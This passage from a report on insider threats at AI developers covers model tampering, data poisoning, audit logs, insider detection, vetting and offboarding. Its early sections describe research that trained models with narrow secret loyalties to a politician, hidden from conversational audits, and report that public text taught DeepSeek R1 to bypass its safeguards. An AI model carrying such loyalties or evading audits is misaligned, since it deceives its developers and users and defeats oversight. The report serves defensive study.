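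The two 2026 reports differ on whether such attacks already happen. Reese and colleagues wrote that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Banerjee and Aarne cite an outsider, the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories in 2025. They say the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned a way around its own safeguards from that text. The reports may differ only in whether they count a researcher's demonstration as an attack.

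### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organization while appearing to work normally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power. Banerjee and Aarne apply this concern to AI company executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that should catch them. An executive could use a secretly loyal model to shape public debate or pursue private interests through AI agents.

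The part of this argument about executive power is plausible, since many companies let senior people waive rules. Banerjee and Aarne support it with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, which show that powerful executives sometimes deceive the public but not that any of them would tamper with a model. The rest is largely conjecture. They cite no case of an executive tampering with a model, and in June 2026 they judged that models still lacked the abilities needed to scheme persistently on someone's behalf, though they expect that models may gain these abilities soon.

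A much simpler version is already possible. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favor one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act on them. They did so in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations where they were supposed to behave normally.

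Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone. None of their five questioning methods found anything unless the auditor knew which politician the model favored. Knowing only which circumstances activated the loyalty was not enough. When the auditor knew the politician, the best method succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most methods did much worse. Auditors who knew everything saw the behavior more often, but the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers before the loyalty training.

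The audits were small, with 30 attempts for each method and model. The loyalty was also narrow and often failed to appear in automated audits, which made it harder to find but less useful to an attacker. Nobody has shown that a developer's own staff, with access to the weights and training records, would miss it.

The loyalty also took far more training data than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 percent. If more sophisticated loyalties need even more data, an insider would have more material to hide, which is a reason to inspect the data as well as the model.

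Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When the share was about 3 percent, one of the three worst-rated conversations was poisoned. A developer could investigate a handful of warnings like these.

Poisoned documents are much harder to find by random sampling when they are rare. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none. The developer could check every document, but a checker that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of clean ones would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne also describe newer forms of poisoning that an AI checker failed to filter out even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

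### Signed changes and recorded data origins

Banerjee and Aarne group the defenses into four approaches: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and limiting the harm a compromised model can do in use, which they call AI control. The first three can prevent tampering or expose it before release.

A second engineer should review each change to training code before the cluster runs it. The developer can enforce this with digital signatures. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and the author and reviewer sign it with their private keys. If anyone later alters even a single character, the hash no longer matches and the cluster will not run the code. The same method works for datasets, reward rules and checkpoints.

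A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. A malicious researcher can sign a poisoned dataset, and a careless reviewer can approve it, so signatures are most useful against secret replacements and for finding out afterward who was responsible.

Records of where training data came from help when inspection fails to catch poisoned data. For text from the web, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and the time of collection. For text that a model wrote, the record should name the model, because a compromised model can pass its traits to a successor through data that looks harmless. The developer should also log every time it filters or alters the data, and keep the data in storage that doesn't allow overwriting. If a supplier or employee later turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer can then identify which models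 were trained on their data without having to detect the poison.

Filters need protection too, since someone who weakens a filter can let poisoned data through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to check that a filter still catches them. They also suggest dividing the filters among teams so that few people understand them all, but they admit this could slow the work and give those few people more power.

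### Logs of training runs

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the record visible. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry invalidates every hash after it. The log should be on a system that the training team can't alter, and its administrators need monitoring too.

The log of a training run would ideally contain everything needed to check how the model changed at each step. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this could take far too much storage. If a 2-terabyte model trains for 100,000 steps, saving the weights alone at every step would take 200,000 terabytes. A developer can instead keep occasional checkpoints and log the code version, settings and data used between them.

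An auditor could then repeat part of the run and see whether the recorded code and data produce the next checkpoint. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour, which gives 2,160 segments. Repeating 22 of them at random adds about 1 percent to the computing cost. If someone had secretly departed from the record in 200 segments, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − 200/2,160)^22 ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent.

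If only one segment was affected, the chance would be about 1 percent. The check also works only if repeated training gives the same result, and at present it usually doesn't, partly because thousands of chips may add numbers in a different order each time. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on repeatable training. Even a perfect repetition would miss poisoned data that the log had recorded as approved.

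A finished model is easier to verify because its weights no longer change. The developer can regularly compare the hash of the model that customers use with the hash of the approved one, preferably through hardware that the server's administrators can't manipulate. Reese and colleagues also point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keeps replacing its computing environments so that unauthorized changes don't last. But if an insider has tampered with the approved version, every replacement will restore the tampering.

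### Independent tests and separate approval

People who train a model shouldn't be the only ones who test it. They have an interest in its success, and a malicious trainer could adapt the model to pass tests she knows about in advance. A separate team should choose some tests that the trainers don't see, run them on the signed checkpoint, and send the results directly to whoever decides on release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing at every major stage of training, which also narrows down when a problem began.

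Even independent testers may still fail to trigger rare behavior. If a backdoor appears in one of every million ordinary conversations, a test of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it. Testers therefore also need access to the weights and training records. Banerjee and Aarne consider testing through conversation alone inadequate and favor combining analysis of the weights with audits of the data.

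People who neither trained the model nor report to those who did should approve its release. They would confirm that the tests were complete and that the model being released is the one that passed. With this check and two-person authorization for changes to data and code, an ordinary employee who wanted to tamper with a model would need help, or a careless colleague, at several points.

Most of these measures slow development, and Banerjee and Aarne describe all four approaches as significantly underdeveloped. Signing code and checkpoints is probably the sensible place to start, because the techniques are well established and don't require anyone to recognize a backdoor. Repeatable training and reliable tests for secret loyalties still need research.

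Separation of duties is hardest to enforce against executives. If a chief executive can waive the review, replace the approvers or order an administrator to skip the log, the controls restrain everyone except the person most central to concerns about secret loyalties. The rules have to apply to senior leaders too, and any emergency exception should require the consent of someone those leaders can't dismiss.

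## Detecting misuse of legitimate access

Access limits, approvals and signed changes restrict what insiders can do and leave records of what they did. Detection means searching those records for signs of misuse. Insiders are harder to detect than outside attackers because a malicious employee logs in, opens files and moves data much as honest colleagues do.

### From a record to a case

Suppose a researcher's account opens 60 design documents from another team's project late one evening. Several sources could help the company work out what happened.

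| Source | What it might add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | The account, the documents and the times | Whether the researcher was the person at the keyboard |
| Data-transfer record | 200 megabytes went from her laptop to an outside storage service an hour later | What the files contained, if someone encrypted them first |
| Device and badge data | The laptop belongs to the company, and her badge opened no doors that evening | Whether she was working from home or someone else had the laptop |
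| Room sweep | A hidden recorder or camera, which may leave nothing in the network's logs | Who put it there |
| Report from a colleague | She has talked about joining a competitor | Whether the colleague heard correctly or holds a grudge |

Sweeps can also be a useful source. A team that searches for surveillance equipment found the recorder at OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

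Software gathers the records in one place and links those that belong to the same person, who may appear as a username in the access log and a number in the badge system. It then applies rules, behavior analytics or both. A rule is a fixed condition, such as an alert for any upload of more than 100 megabytes to a personal storage account. Rules are easy to explain, but they detect only what their writers thought of. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds that rules take a lot of manual upkeep and tend to raise false alarms when a company's systems change.

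Behavior analytics software flags activity that is unusual for a person or role. It may compare someone's activity with their own past behavior or with that of their peers. *Facade* (2024) describes one such system, which helps protect Google. The system learns from ordinary access logs, without examples of attacks, and uses the history of who has accessed a document, database or internal service. A chip designer who opens a chip design should therefore look less unusual than a recruiter who opens the same file. The paper claims an extremely low false alarm rate. This is encouraging because the system runs in a real company, but the claim comes from the system's own developers.

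An alert then goes to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation, such as the researcher having joined the other project that morning. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* reported in 2024 on an OpenAI job advertisement for similar work, which included correlating data from various sources, using behavior analytics, and investigating discreetly with the legal and personnel departments. If the analyst finds no good explanation, she opens a case, a documented inquiry that can confirm or refute the suspicion.

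Angdembay stressed in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) that an alert by itself establishes very little. A day may score high because it was unusual for that worker, because the worker differs from the people whose records trained the detector, or because the log contains details that are hard to predict. The analyst can't tell from the score alone which of these reasons applies.

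### Why most alerts are wrong

Malicious insiders are so rare that even an accurate test mostly flags honest people. Take a company with 5,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. Once a month it runs a test that flags 90 percent of the malicious and 1 percent of everyone else. On average the test flags

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 malicious people, and

4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50 honest people.

The share of alerts that are right is therefore

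1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percent.

The test wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest employees, but only about 1 in 29 alerts involves a malicious insider.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and the example supports this. Catching every malicious employee instead of 90 percent of them would raise the share of correct alerts to only 3.8 percent, while flagging 0.1 percent of honest staff instead of 1 percent would raise it to about 26 percent.

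At four hours each, fifty false alarms a month would take 2,400 hours a year, somewhat more than one analyst's working year, which a frontier developer can afford. The bigger problem is that an analyst who has closed 100 false alarms in a row may close the next alarm without much thought, as a busy approver does with access requests. False alarms also harm honest staff. If they fell at random, about 11 percent of honest staff would come under suspicion at least once a year (1 − 0.99^12). In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly because their jobs are unusual.

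A company can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, on the grounds that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Waiting may be reasonable when someone appears to be copying documents over many months, as Linwei Ding did. It makes no sense for model weights, which someone could transfer out over a fast, unrestricted connection in under half an hour. The company needs to block such transfers automatically, and an analyst can investigate afterward.

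### Requiring two signals

Suppose that the company flags only people who set off two independent signals, each as accurate as the first test. It then flags

2 × 0.90^2 = 1.62 malicious people, and

4,998 × 0.01^2 ≈ 0.5 honest people.

About 76 percent of alerts are now correct, but the company catches 81 percent of malicious insiders instead of 90 percent, which seems like a very good tradeoff.

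Real signals are rarely independent. A researcher who joins a new project opens unfamiliar code, works late before the first deadline and moves more data than usual, all for the same innocent reason. Two signals can also give false alarms together because software calculates both from the same log, or because both reflect something lasting about the person, such as living in a distant time zone. If 30 percent of the honest people who set off the first signal also set off the second, most of the benefit of combining them disappears.

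| Rule for an alert | Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Both of two independent signals | 1.62 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Both of two related signals | 1.62 | 15 | 10% |
| Either of two independent signals | 1.98 | 99 | 2% |

The company should combine signals from different kinds of sources. A badge record and a transfer record are more independent of each other than two statistics from one access log. A colleague's report is especially valuable if the colleague didn't know about the alert. If an analyst tells a manager about the alert before asking whether he has noticed anything odd, the manager's answer is no longer independent evidence.

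Knowing what is normal at a particular company also helps, because a midnight login means little if half the researchers work at that hour. The Insider Threat Lab at MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit research organization, compares patterns of malicious activity with an organization's own baseline to reduce false alarms.

A rule that requires two kinds of evidence will miss some insiders, however good the detector is. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated a company with a careless engineer who left passwords in his code and did nothing else wrong, so he would never set off a second signal. The sensible response is to set thresholds by type of misuse, because a live password in shared code justifies action by itself and a late login does not.

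### How researchers test detectors

Companies almost never release records of their own staff, so most published tests use invented records. The standard source is the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData produced for a program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how software simulated employees with jobs, friends, personalities and varying job satisfaction, and how the team added a small number of incidents planned with counterintelligence experts. In one, an employee whose colleagues have lost their jobs grows angry, becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox.

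The dataset has several releases. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 covers 1,000 simulated employees from January 2010 to June 2011. Of their 32.8 million recorded activities, 7,316 are malicious, all carried out by 70 employees. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious. The logs cover logins, removable drives, web browsing, email and files. Because the employees are simulated, the data doesn't violate anyone's privacy, and researchers know which employees are malicious.

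Many studies report an F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of misuse that the detector finds, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Yu and colleagues found that existing detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a dataset they made with language-model agents. The agents played the staff of three 20-person organizations for a month, and some carried out attacks of 15 types. All the detectors also did much worse when the test conditions differed from those in training, so they may do poorly at a company whose teams and tools change every few months.

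False alarms per day are easier to interpret than F1. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that a method that weighs several kinds of evidence together cut false alarms from 79.72 to 6.32 a day on CERT release 4.2. If false alarms grew in proportion to headcount, a company of 5,000 would still face about 32 a day. Another method in the comparison raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but found almost none of the insiders. The paper mistakenly calls CERT a real company's data, but the data is simulated, so the results are not evidence that the method works outside a simulation.

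### Language models as detectors

A language model can read chat messages, emails and login records together, and it doesn't need labeled attacks to learn from. But *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) reports poor results from giving models raw log entries and asking for a verdict. Without examples, the best F1 score was about 0.31.

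Splitting the work between two models improved results. One model read ten events at a time and scored them on 17 indicators, such as after-hours activity, removable drive use, and access that didn't fit the person's role. The second read those scores in order and looked for sustained bursts. On release 5.2, the best version beat the previous leading language-model system by 11.4 percentage points.

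However, 46 percent of the test sequences were malicious, and all the harmless ones came from the same 99 malicious employees. The test therefore measured whether the system could find the malicious episode in a known insider's history, which is much easier than finding the insider among 2,000 people. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their precision figures don't reflect the true rate of misuse.

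Flynt compared ten language models on 2,904 simulated records, 106 of them malicious. Eight models had identical F1 scores in the first round of sorting. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in the number of false alarms they raised along the way. In one scenario, an attacker phoned an employee and then logged in to the employee's account. The weaker models noticed the attack but classified the employee as the culprit, so a company that relied on them would have started by investigating the victim. The simulation had only three insiders, and the rankings could easily change with more.

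Angdembay studied a different design, in which a language model learns to predict the logs of workers with no recorded misuse, and any day it predicts badly gets a high score. The logs in this test also described each worker's job and simulated personality. A score based on the full logs ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's normal days about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Scoring only behavior raised the figure to 85 percent, because the full score had partly reflected workers' jobs and personalities.

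This fault could make the same honest people look suspicious every month, and a second signal with the same fault would seem to confirm the suspicion. The usual explanations of a model's score may not reveal the problem. Angdembay disabled five internal features that were most active on days of misuse and could be mistaken for signs of insider behavior. The model's predictions got worse, but no more on days of misuse than on normal days.

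### From a simulated office to a research laboratory

*Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* calls CERT release 4.2 a "dense needles" dataset because it contains an unrealistically high number of attacks. Seven percent of its employees are malicious, compared with 0.04 percent in the company of 5,000. The test that was right in 3.5 percent of its alerts in that company would flag 63 malicious employees and about nine honest ones in release 4.2, so 87 percent of its alerts would be right. Its F1 score would rise from 0.07 to 0.89 without any improvement in the test.

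The dataset's makers also decided in advance what suspicious behavior looks like. In their notes, they tell researchers that after-hours logins are "intended to be significant" and that each employee's average habits persist from day to day. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real records, so they chose most of the settings ad hoc. They concluded that such data can be used to confirm that a detector finds, say, the heaviest users of removable drives, but not to show that those users are more likely to be malicious. A high score on CERT therefore means that the detector found the behavior the dataset's makers planted.

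Employees' habits at an AI developer are much less steady than those in the CERT dataset, and their work leaves different records. CERT has no records of training jobs, checkpoints or code repositories, and Flynt points out that it also lacks records from the services that verify employees' logins. Real logs are also messier. Glasser and Lindauer deliberately added some errors to their data and found that real data had errors in different places.

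In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) sensibly used CERT to study how detection works rather than to predict performance. In their tests, brief misuse showed up mainly in whether an activity happened at all. The amount of activity helped more with longer misuse, but it became unreliable once they added noise. If that holds in practice, it is another reason to watch where a researcher sends data rather than how much she sends. Their scores are probably too high because they tuned the detector's weights on the test data.

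Some tests are more realistic. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, inserted fictional misuse into records of real people's activity. The *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) includes attacks that real participants staged in a 30-day exercise, though its harmless activity is simulated.

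A frontier developer could go further and have authorized staff act out misuse on its own systems without warning the analysts. Detecting 20 out of 20 attempts would still leave some doubt, because a program that detects 86 percent of such attempts has about a 5 percent chance of that result (0.86^20). But the company would learn more about its own detection from this exercise than from a score of 0.99 on a simulated office from 2010, and it could count false alarms at the same time.

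### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that the security team plants where a thief might look and that nobody needs for their work. Opening it raises an alert. Decoys deal with the base-rate problem directly because honest employees have little reason to open them.

Suppose that in a given month 30 percent of malicious insiders open a decoy, and 0.02 percent of honest staff open one by accident. In the company of 5,000, this would produce an average of 0.6 true alerts and one false alert a month, so about 38 percent of alerts would be correct. The decoy would miss most malicious insiders, but each alert would be about eleven times as likely to be correct as one from the monthly test. These rates are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

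There is little public evidence on decoys. Glasser and Lindauer included them in the CERT data and had real statistics for the behavior around them, which was rare for that dataset. The statistics came from a published study of people using someone else's account. Decoys probably work best against such intruders, who have to search for what they want, and less well against an employee who already knows which files matter. Alghamdi and colleagues left the decoy records out of their tests, so their results don't show how well decoys work.

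Backup programs and search tools open every file they can reach, including decoys, so the security team has to exclude their activity to avoid being overwhelmed by false alerts. AI agents that read whole repositories will cause the same problem. The team must also keep decoy datasets out of real training runs.

### Monitoring the people who run the monitoring

Much of the activity that detectors are built to flag is routine for administrators. They copy large files, open other people's folders and work at odd hours when systems fail. Yu and colleagues describe an insider who gains administrator rights and then takes data, leaving logs that look like normal administration except for subtle anomalies. As early as 2005, ISA's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* recommended extra caution with administrators and other privileged users.

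It is more useful to compare an administrator's actions with her assigned work than with her past behavior. If 100 administrators each take 20 privileged actions a week, software can match the 2,000 actions to repair requests and approved changes. If 98 percent match, a reviewer has a manageable 40 left to check.

All of this depends on accurate logs. Yu and colleagues assumed in their simulation that nobody had tampered with the logging system, but a company can't assume that the people who run its logging system won't tamper with it. Each machine should immediately send its log entries to a separate store that the machine's administrators can't change. The store can link the entries by hashes, like the log of a training run.

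Someone who controls the whole store could still defeat this link by editing an entry and recalculating all the hashes after it. The company can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every hour, changing any entry more than an hour old will create a mismatch. Hashes also can't reveal an event that no machine recorded, so the store should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending entries or skips a number in the sequence.

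Companies must also keep access logs long enough to investigate slow thefts. One that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the early evidence of a theft as slow as Ding's.

Security analysts need oversight too, because they can search colleagues' records, close alerts and change detection rules. The system should log their searches, and someone outside the team should review the logs. A second person should approve any change that weakens a detection rule or exempts an account from it. Analysts should not handle alerts about themselves or close friends, and executives should not be able to have an alert closed on their own authority.

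### Misuse that leaves little trace

Logs record actions on company systems, so misuse is hardest to detect when it happens elsewhere. A researcher who explains a training technique to a friend creates no record at the company. Logs may show that she read about the technique months earlier, but reading about it was part of her job. Sweeping a meeting room for recorders likewise won't detect an attendee who later repeats the discussion from memory.

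Some misuse leaves a full record that looks innocent. If a reviewer knowingly approves a poisoned dataset, the log shows who approved it and when, just as it would for an honest mistake. The same is true when a manager grants an unnecessary exception. Independently testing the data or the model is more likely to expose the harm than studying the reviewer's habits.

Sometimes the only sign of misuse is missing activity. Flynt's simulation included "ghost logins", in which an account logs in successfully and then does nothing. A detector that scores events one at a time has nothing unusual to score, so the security team has to search for logins that weren't followed by the expected activity.

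More surveillance of staff would do little to stop them from carrying ideas out in their heads or approving requests in bad faith, and the law limits how far an employer can go. Smaller project groups, independent review and colleagues who are willing to speak up offer better protection against both. A company's detection statistics can also overstate how much misuse it catches. If 40 percent of misuse leaves no usable trace, a detector that finds 90 percent of the rest finds only 54 percent of the total, and its operators may never learn about the remainder.

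## Screening, supporting and offboarding staff

Some misuse leaves no trace that a detector could find, so a company also depends on whom it hires, how it treats them and how they leave. Hiring checks are most useful against planted insiders. Managers and colleagues are better placed to notice an employee who turns against the company later.

### Checks at hiring

Before hiring someone, a company should confirm the applicant's identity, speak to former employers and ask about conflicts of interest, such as a second job or a stake in a competitor. It should look up the former employers' contact details itself, since a dishonest applicant can supply a friend's phone number. Gekker and colleagues wrote that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. These checks may expose an invented job, but they are weak against an applicant who uses someone else's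 real record.

North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. Its workers take remote technology jobs under false identities and pass most of their pay to the government. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the proceeds at an estimated $800 million a year. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over one scheme that allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. In April 2026 the department announced sentences of nine years and nearly eight years for two Americans who had operated "laptop farms" for that scheme (Neuberger and McMahon, 2026, *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work*).

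In a laptop farm, a helper keeps company laptops in an American home while workers abroad control them remotely. An employer that checks a laptop's location sees an American address, which doesn't reveal who is typing.

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a North Korean IT worker in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. According to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024), the company had interviewed the applicant four times by video, run a background check and compared the applicant with the photo on the application. The applicant had used the identity of a real person in the United States and a stock photo altered with AI. KnowBe4's security team then noticed suspicious activity. In *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, the chief executive, Sjouwerman (2024), wrote that the worker gained no illegal access and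 that the company lost no data.

The background check may have been accurate about the person whose identity the worker had stolen, but it couldn't establish that this was the person on the screen. The four interviews also added less than four independent checks would have, because all of them relied on the same false identity. In detection, related signals likewise add less than independent ones.

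In January 2025, the FBI advised employers to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person. That is still good advice, but it is less of a guarantee than it was. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued together, warns that stand-ins now attend interviews and sometimes meet employers face to face. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that North Korean IT workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera or verify a fake identity. A company should therefore confirm that the person it interviewed is the person who collects the laptop and does the work, and check again later.

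The alert also lists warning signs, such as refusing video calls, asking for payment in cryptocurrency and seeming to be different people at different times of day. It advises employers to be suspicious when several signs occur together. One sign, a profile that reads like a bad machine translation, also fits many honest applicants writing in a second language. That sign is becoming less useful because language models can produce a fluent profile for anyone.

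Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but the job also gives them an employee's access. In the scheme involving more than 100 companies, prosecutors alleged that someone overseas took export-controlled files from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In a separate indictment, they accused a North Korean of stealing about $740,000 in cryptocurrency from an employer about 15 months after being hired. Another defendant, who had been working for a Serbian company under an alias, allegedly recommended a third defendant for a job there, so a referral from a trusted colleague does not replace a check. Prosecutors did not name any frontier developer as a victim, but they left most of the companies unnamed.

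### Deeper vetting and government clearances

Fully investigating every employee would be slow and intrusive, so most proposals match the depth of vetting to the job. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft scheme of this kind for companies that want protection against the most capable states. The scheme assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the position's access to models and critical infrastructure.

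| Level | Checks | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form and periodic criminal record checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Two-person authorization and notice of travel |
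| SenL-5, which includes custodians of model weights | The same interviews, with the most intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The form is modeled on the US government's security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help.

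Gekker and colleagues argue for government help with screening. A clearance investigation covers a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and may include a polygraph. False answers can have legal consequences. The government could extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run only parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about threats to their company. The specialists consulted for the agenda ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their top ten for importance.

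California law is another reason to involve the government. If a company there pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character, it must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the applicant request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation about access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already says that partnerships with AI companies may include help with vetting. However, an employee who loses a job over a secret assessment can't correct its mistakes, so the arrangement would need an appeal process.

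Clearances also fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, kept his clearance and passed two polygraphs while he spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says vetting provides useful evidence about staff motives but warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, particularly from foreign agents. Gekker and colleagues cite Linwei Ding's thefts from Google as a reason for enhanced checks, but a check when Google hired him in 2019 could not have found a job offer he received in 2022.

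### Renewed checks, disclosure and training

People's circumstances change, so sensitive roles need renewed checks. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. If a serious change, such as a large debt, is equally likely at any time, it will go unnoticed for an average of about nine months under the 18-month schedule and six and a half under the 13-month one, so the shorter interval helps only modestly. They therefore also call for new checks when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern.

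Disclosure can be faster. A company can require staff in sensitive roles to report outside jobs, offers from competitors or foreign governments, and approaches from people who seem too interested in their work. Ding concealed such a job. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has not been convicted by any court, was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

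A malicious employee will not report the offer. But if the company learns of it another way, it can ask about a clear breach of a rule rather than an ambiguous friendship. For honest staff, the rule works only if reporting rarely harms them. An engineer who mentions a dinner with a foreign official and loses her project the next day will not report the next dinner, and neither will her colleagues. The rule also has to be narrow. A researcher whose parents live abroad has foreign contacts every week, and requiring a form for each phone call would make the few reports that matter hard to find.

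Foreign intelligence services often start recruiting people by offering something pleasant. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a US jury convicted in 2021 of conspiring to steal aviation secrets, invited engineers to lecture at a Chinese university. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a stranger at a playground brings a child, makes small talk and gradually asks about work. The company also warns staff about people who offer them money or try to seduce them. It tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

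None of these companies has published evidence that the training works. But it is cheap, and unlike most screening, it doesn't require guessing which employee an outsider will target. The most useful part is probably telling staff whom to call after an odd conversation and that calling won't get them into trouble.

### Help with money, health and coercion

The FBI says North Korean recruiters "strategically target those under financial stress." For a company worried about bribery, a salary advance or help with a debt may therefore be more useful than another monitoring tool. Confidential counseling and paid leave can similarly help someone who is ill or going through a divorce.

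Companies need a separate plan for employees who are being coerced. If somebody threatens to publish an employee's private photographs or harm a relative abroad, she has to believe that the company will provide a lawyer and security advice and contact the police. If she expects to be dismissed, she may comply with the blackmailer instead. The company may still need to suspend her access for a while, but it can keep her on full pay and tell her colleagues nothing.

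Vetting can deter employees from seeking help. Clearance investigations cover mental health treatment, so an employee who fears losing her clearance may avoid seeing a doctor. This leaves her untreated and the company less informed. Employers should keep counselors' records from the security team, with a narrow exception for imminent danger.

### The critical path model

The psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out the best-known account of how an employee comes to do harm in 2015, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In their critical path model, risk builds through a combination of four things:

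- personal predispositions, such as earlier rule-breaking, a psychiatric condition or trouble getting along with others
- stress, which may be personal, professional or financial
- concerning behavior, such as quarrels with colleagues or breaches of security rules
- a poor response by the employer, which may ignore the problem, investigate it badly or dismiss the person in a way that makes matters worse

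For example, an engineer with a history of ignoring rules he considers stupid might miss a promotion while his marriage is ending, start arguing with his team and copy files to an unapproved drive. His manager might avoid the subject for six months and then remove him from the project by email. On this model, the manager's silence and the email are part of the path, and the company controls them more directly than the other parts.

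The evidence comes mainly from reviews of known spies, saboteurs and other insiders, in which these elements recur. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, the US standards agency NIST also finds compelling evidence that disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. But these reviews start with people who did harm, and rarely count the many employees who had the same troubles and harmed nobody. Investigators who already know the outcome will also find warning signs more easily.

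This makes the model a very poor predictor. Return to the company with 5,000 staff, two of them malicious. Suppose that 80 percent of malicious insiders show visible stress and conflict beforehand, and that 15 percent of honest staff do so in the same year. The company would identify

2 × 0.80 = 1.6 malicious people, and

4,998 × 0.15 ≈ 750 honest people.

About one in 470 of these employees would be malicious. Investigating them all would be absurd and would give some a new grievance, but offering them all help is reasonable because a mistaken offer of counseling does little harm. NIST suggests that such signs can guide more focused monitoring, though it also warns about the privacy of personnel records. These numbers are a reason to use the model mainly to train managers.

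It also fits some insiders badly. A planted agent may get along very well with everyone at work, and an ambitious engineer who takes designs to his own start-up may have no grievance.

### When staff leave

When an employee leaves, the company should end her access to buildings, devices and accounts, and change any shared passwords and access keys she knows. Someone who resigns with a month's notice can lose access to weights and sensitive projects at once and spend the month handing over ordinary work. When the company dismisses someone, it should remove her access during the dismissal meeting. It should avoid marching her to the door in public, which is the kind of response that raises risk in the critical path model.

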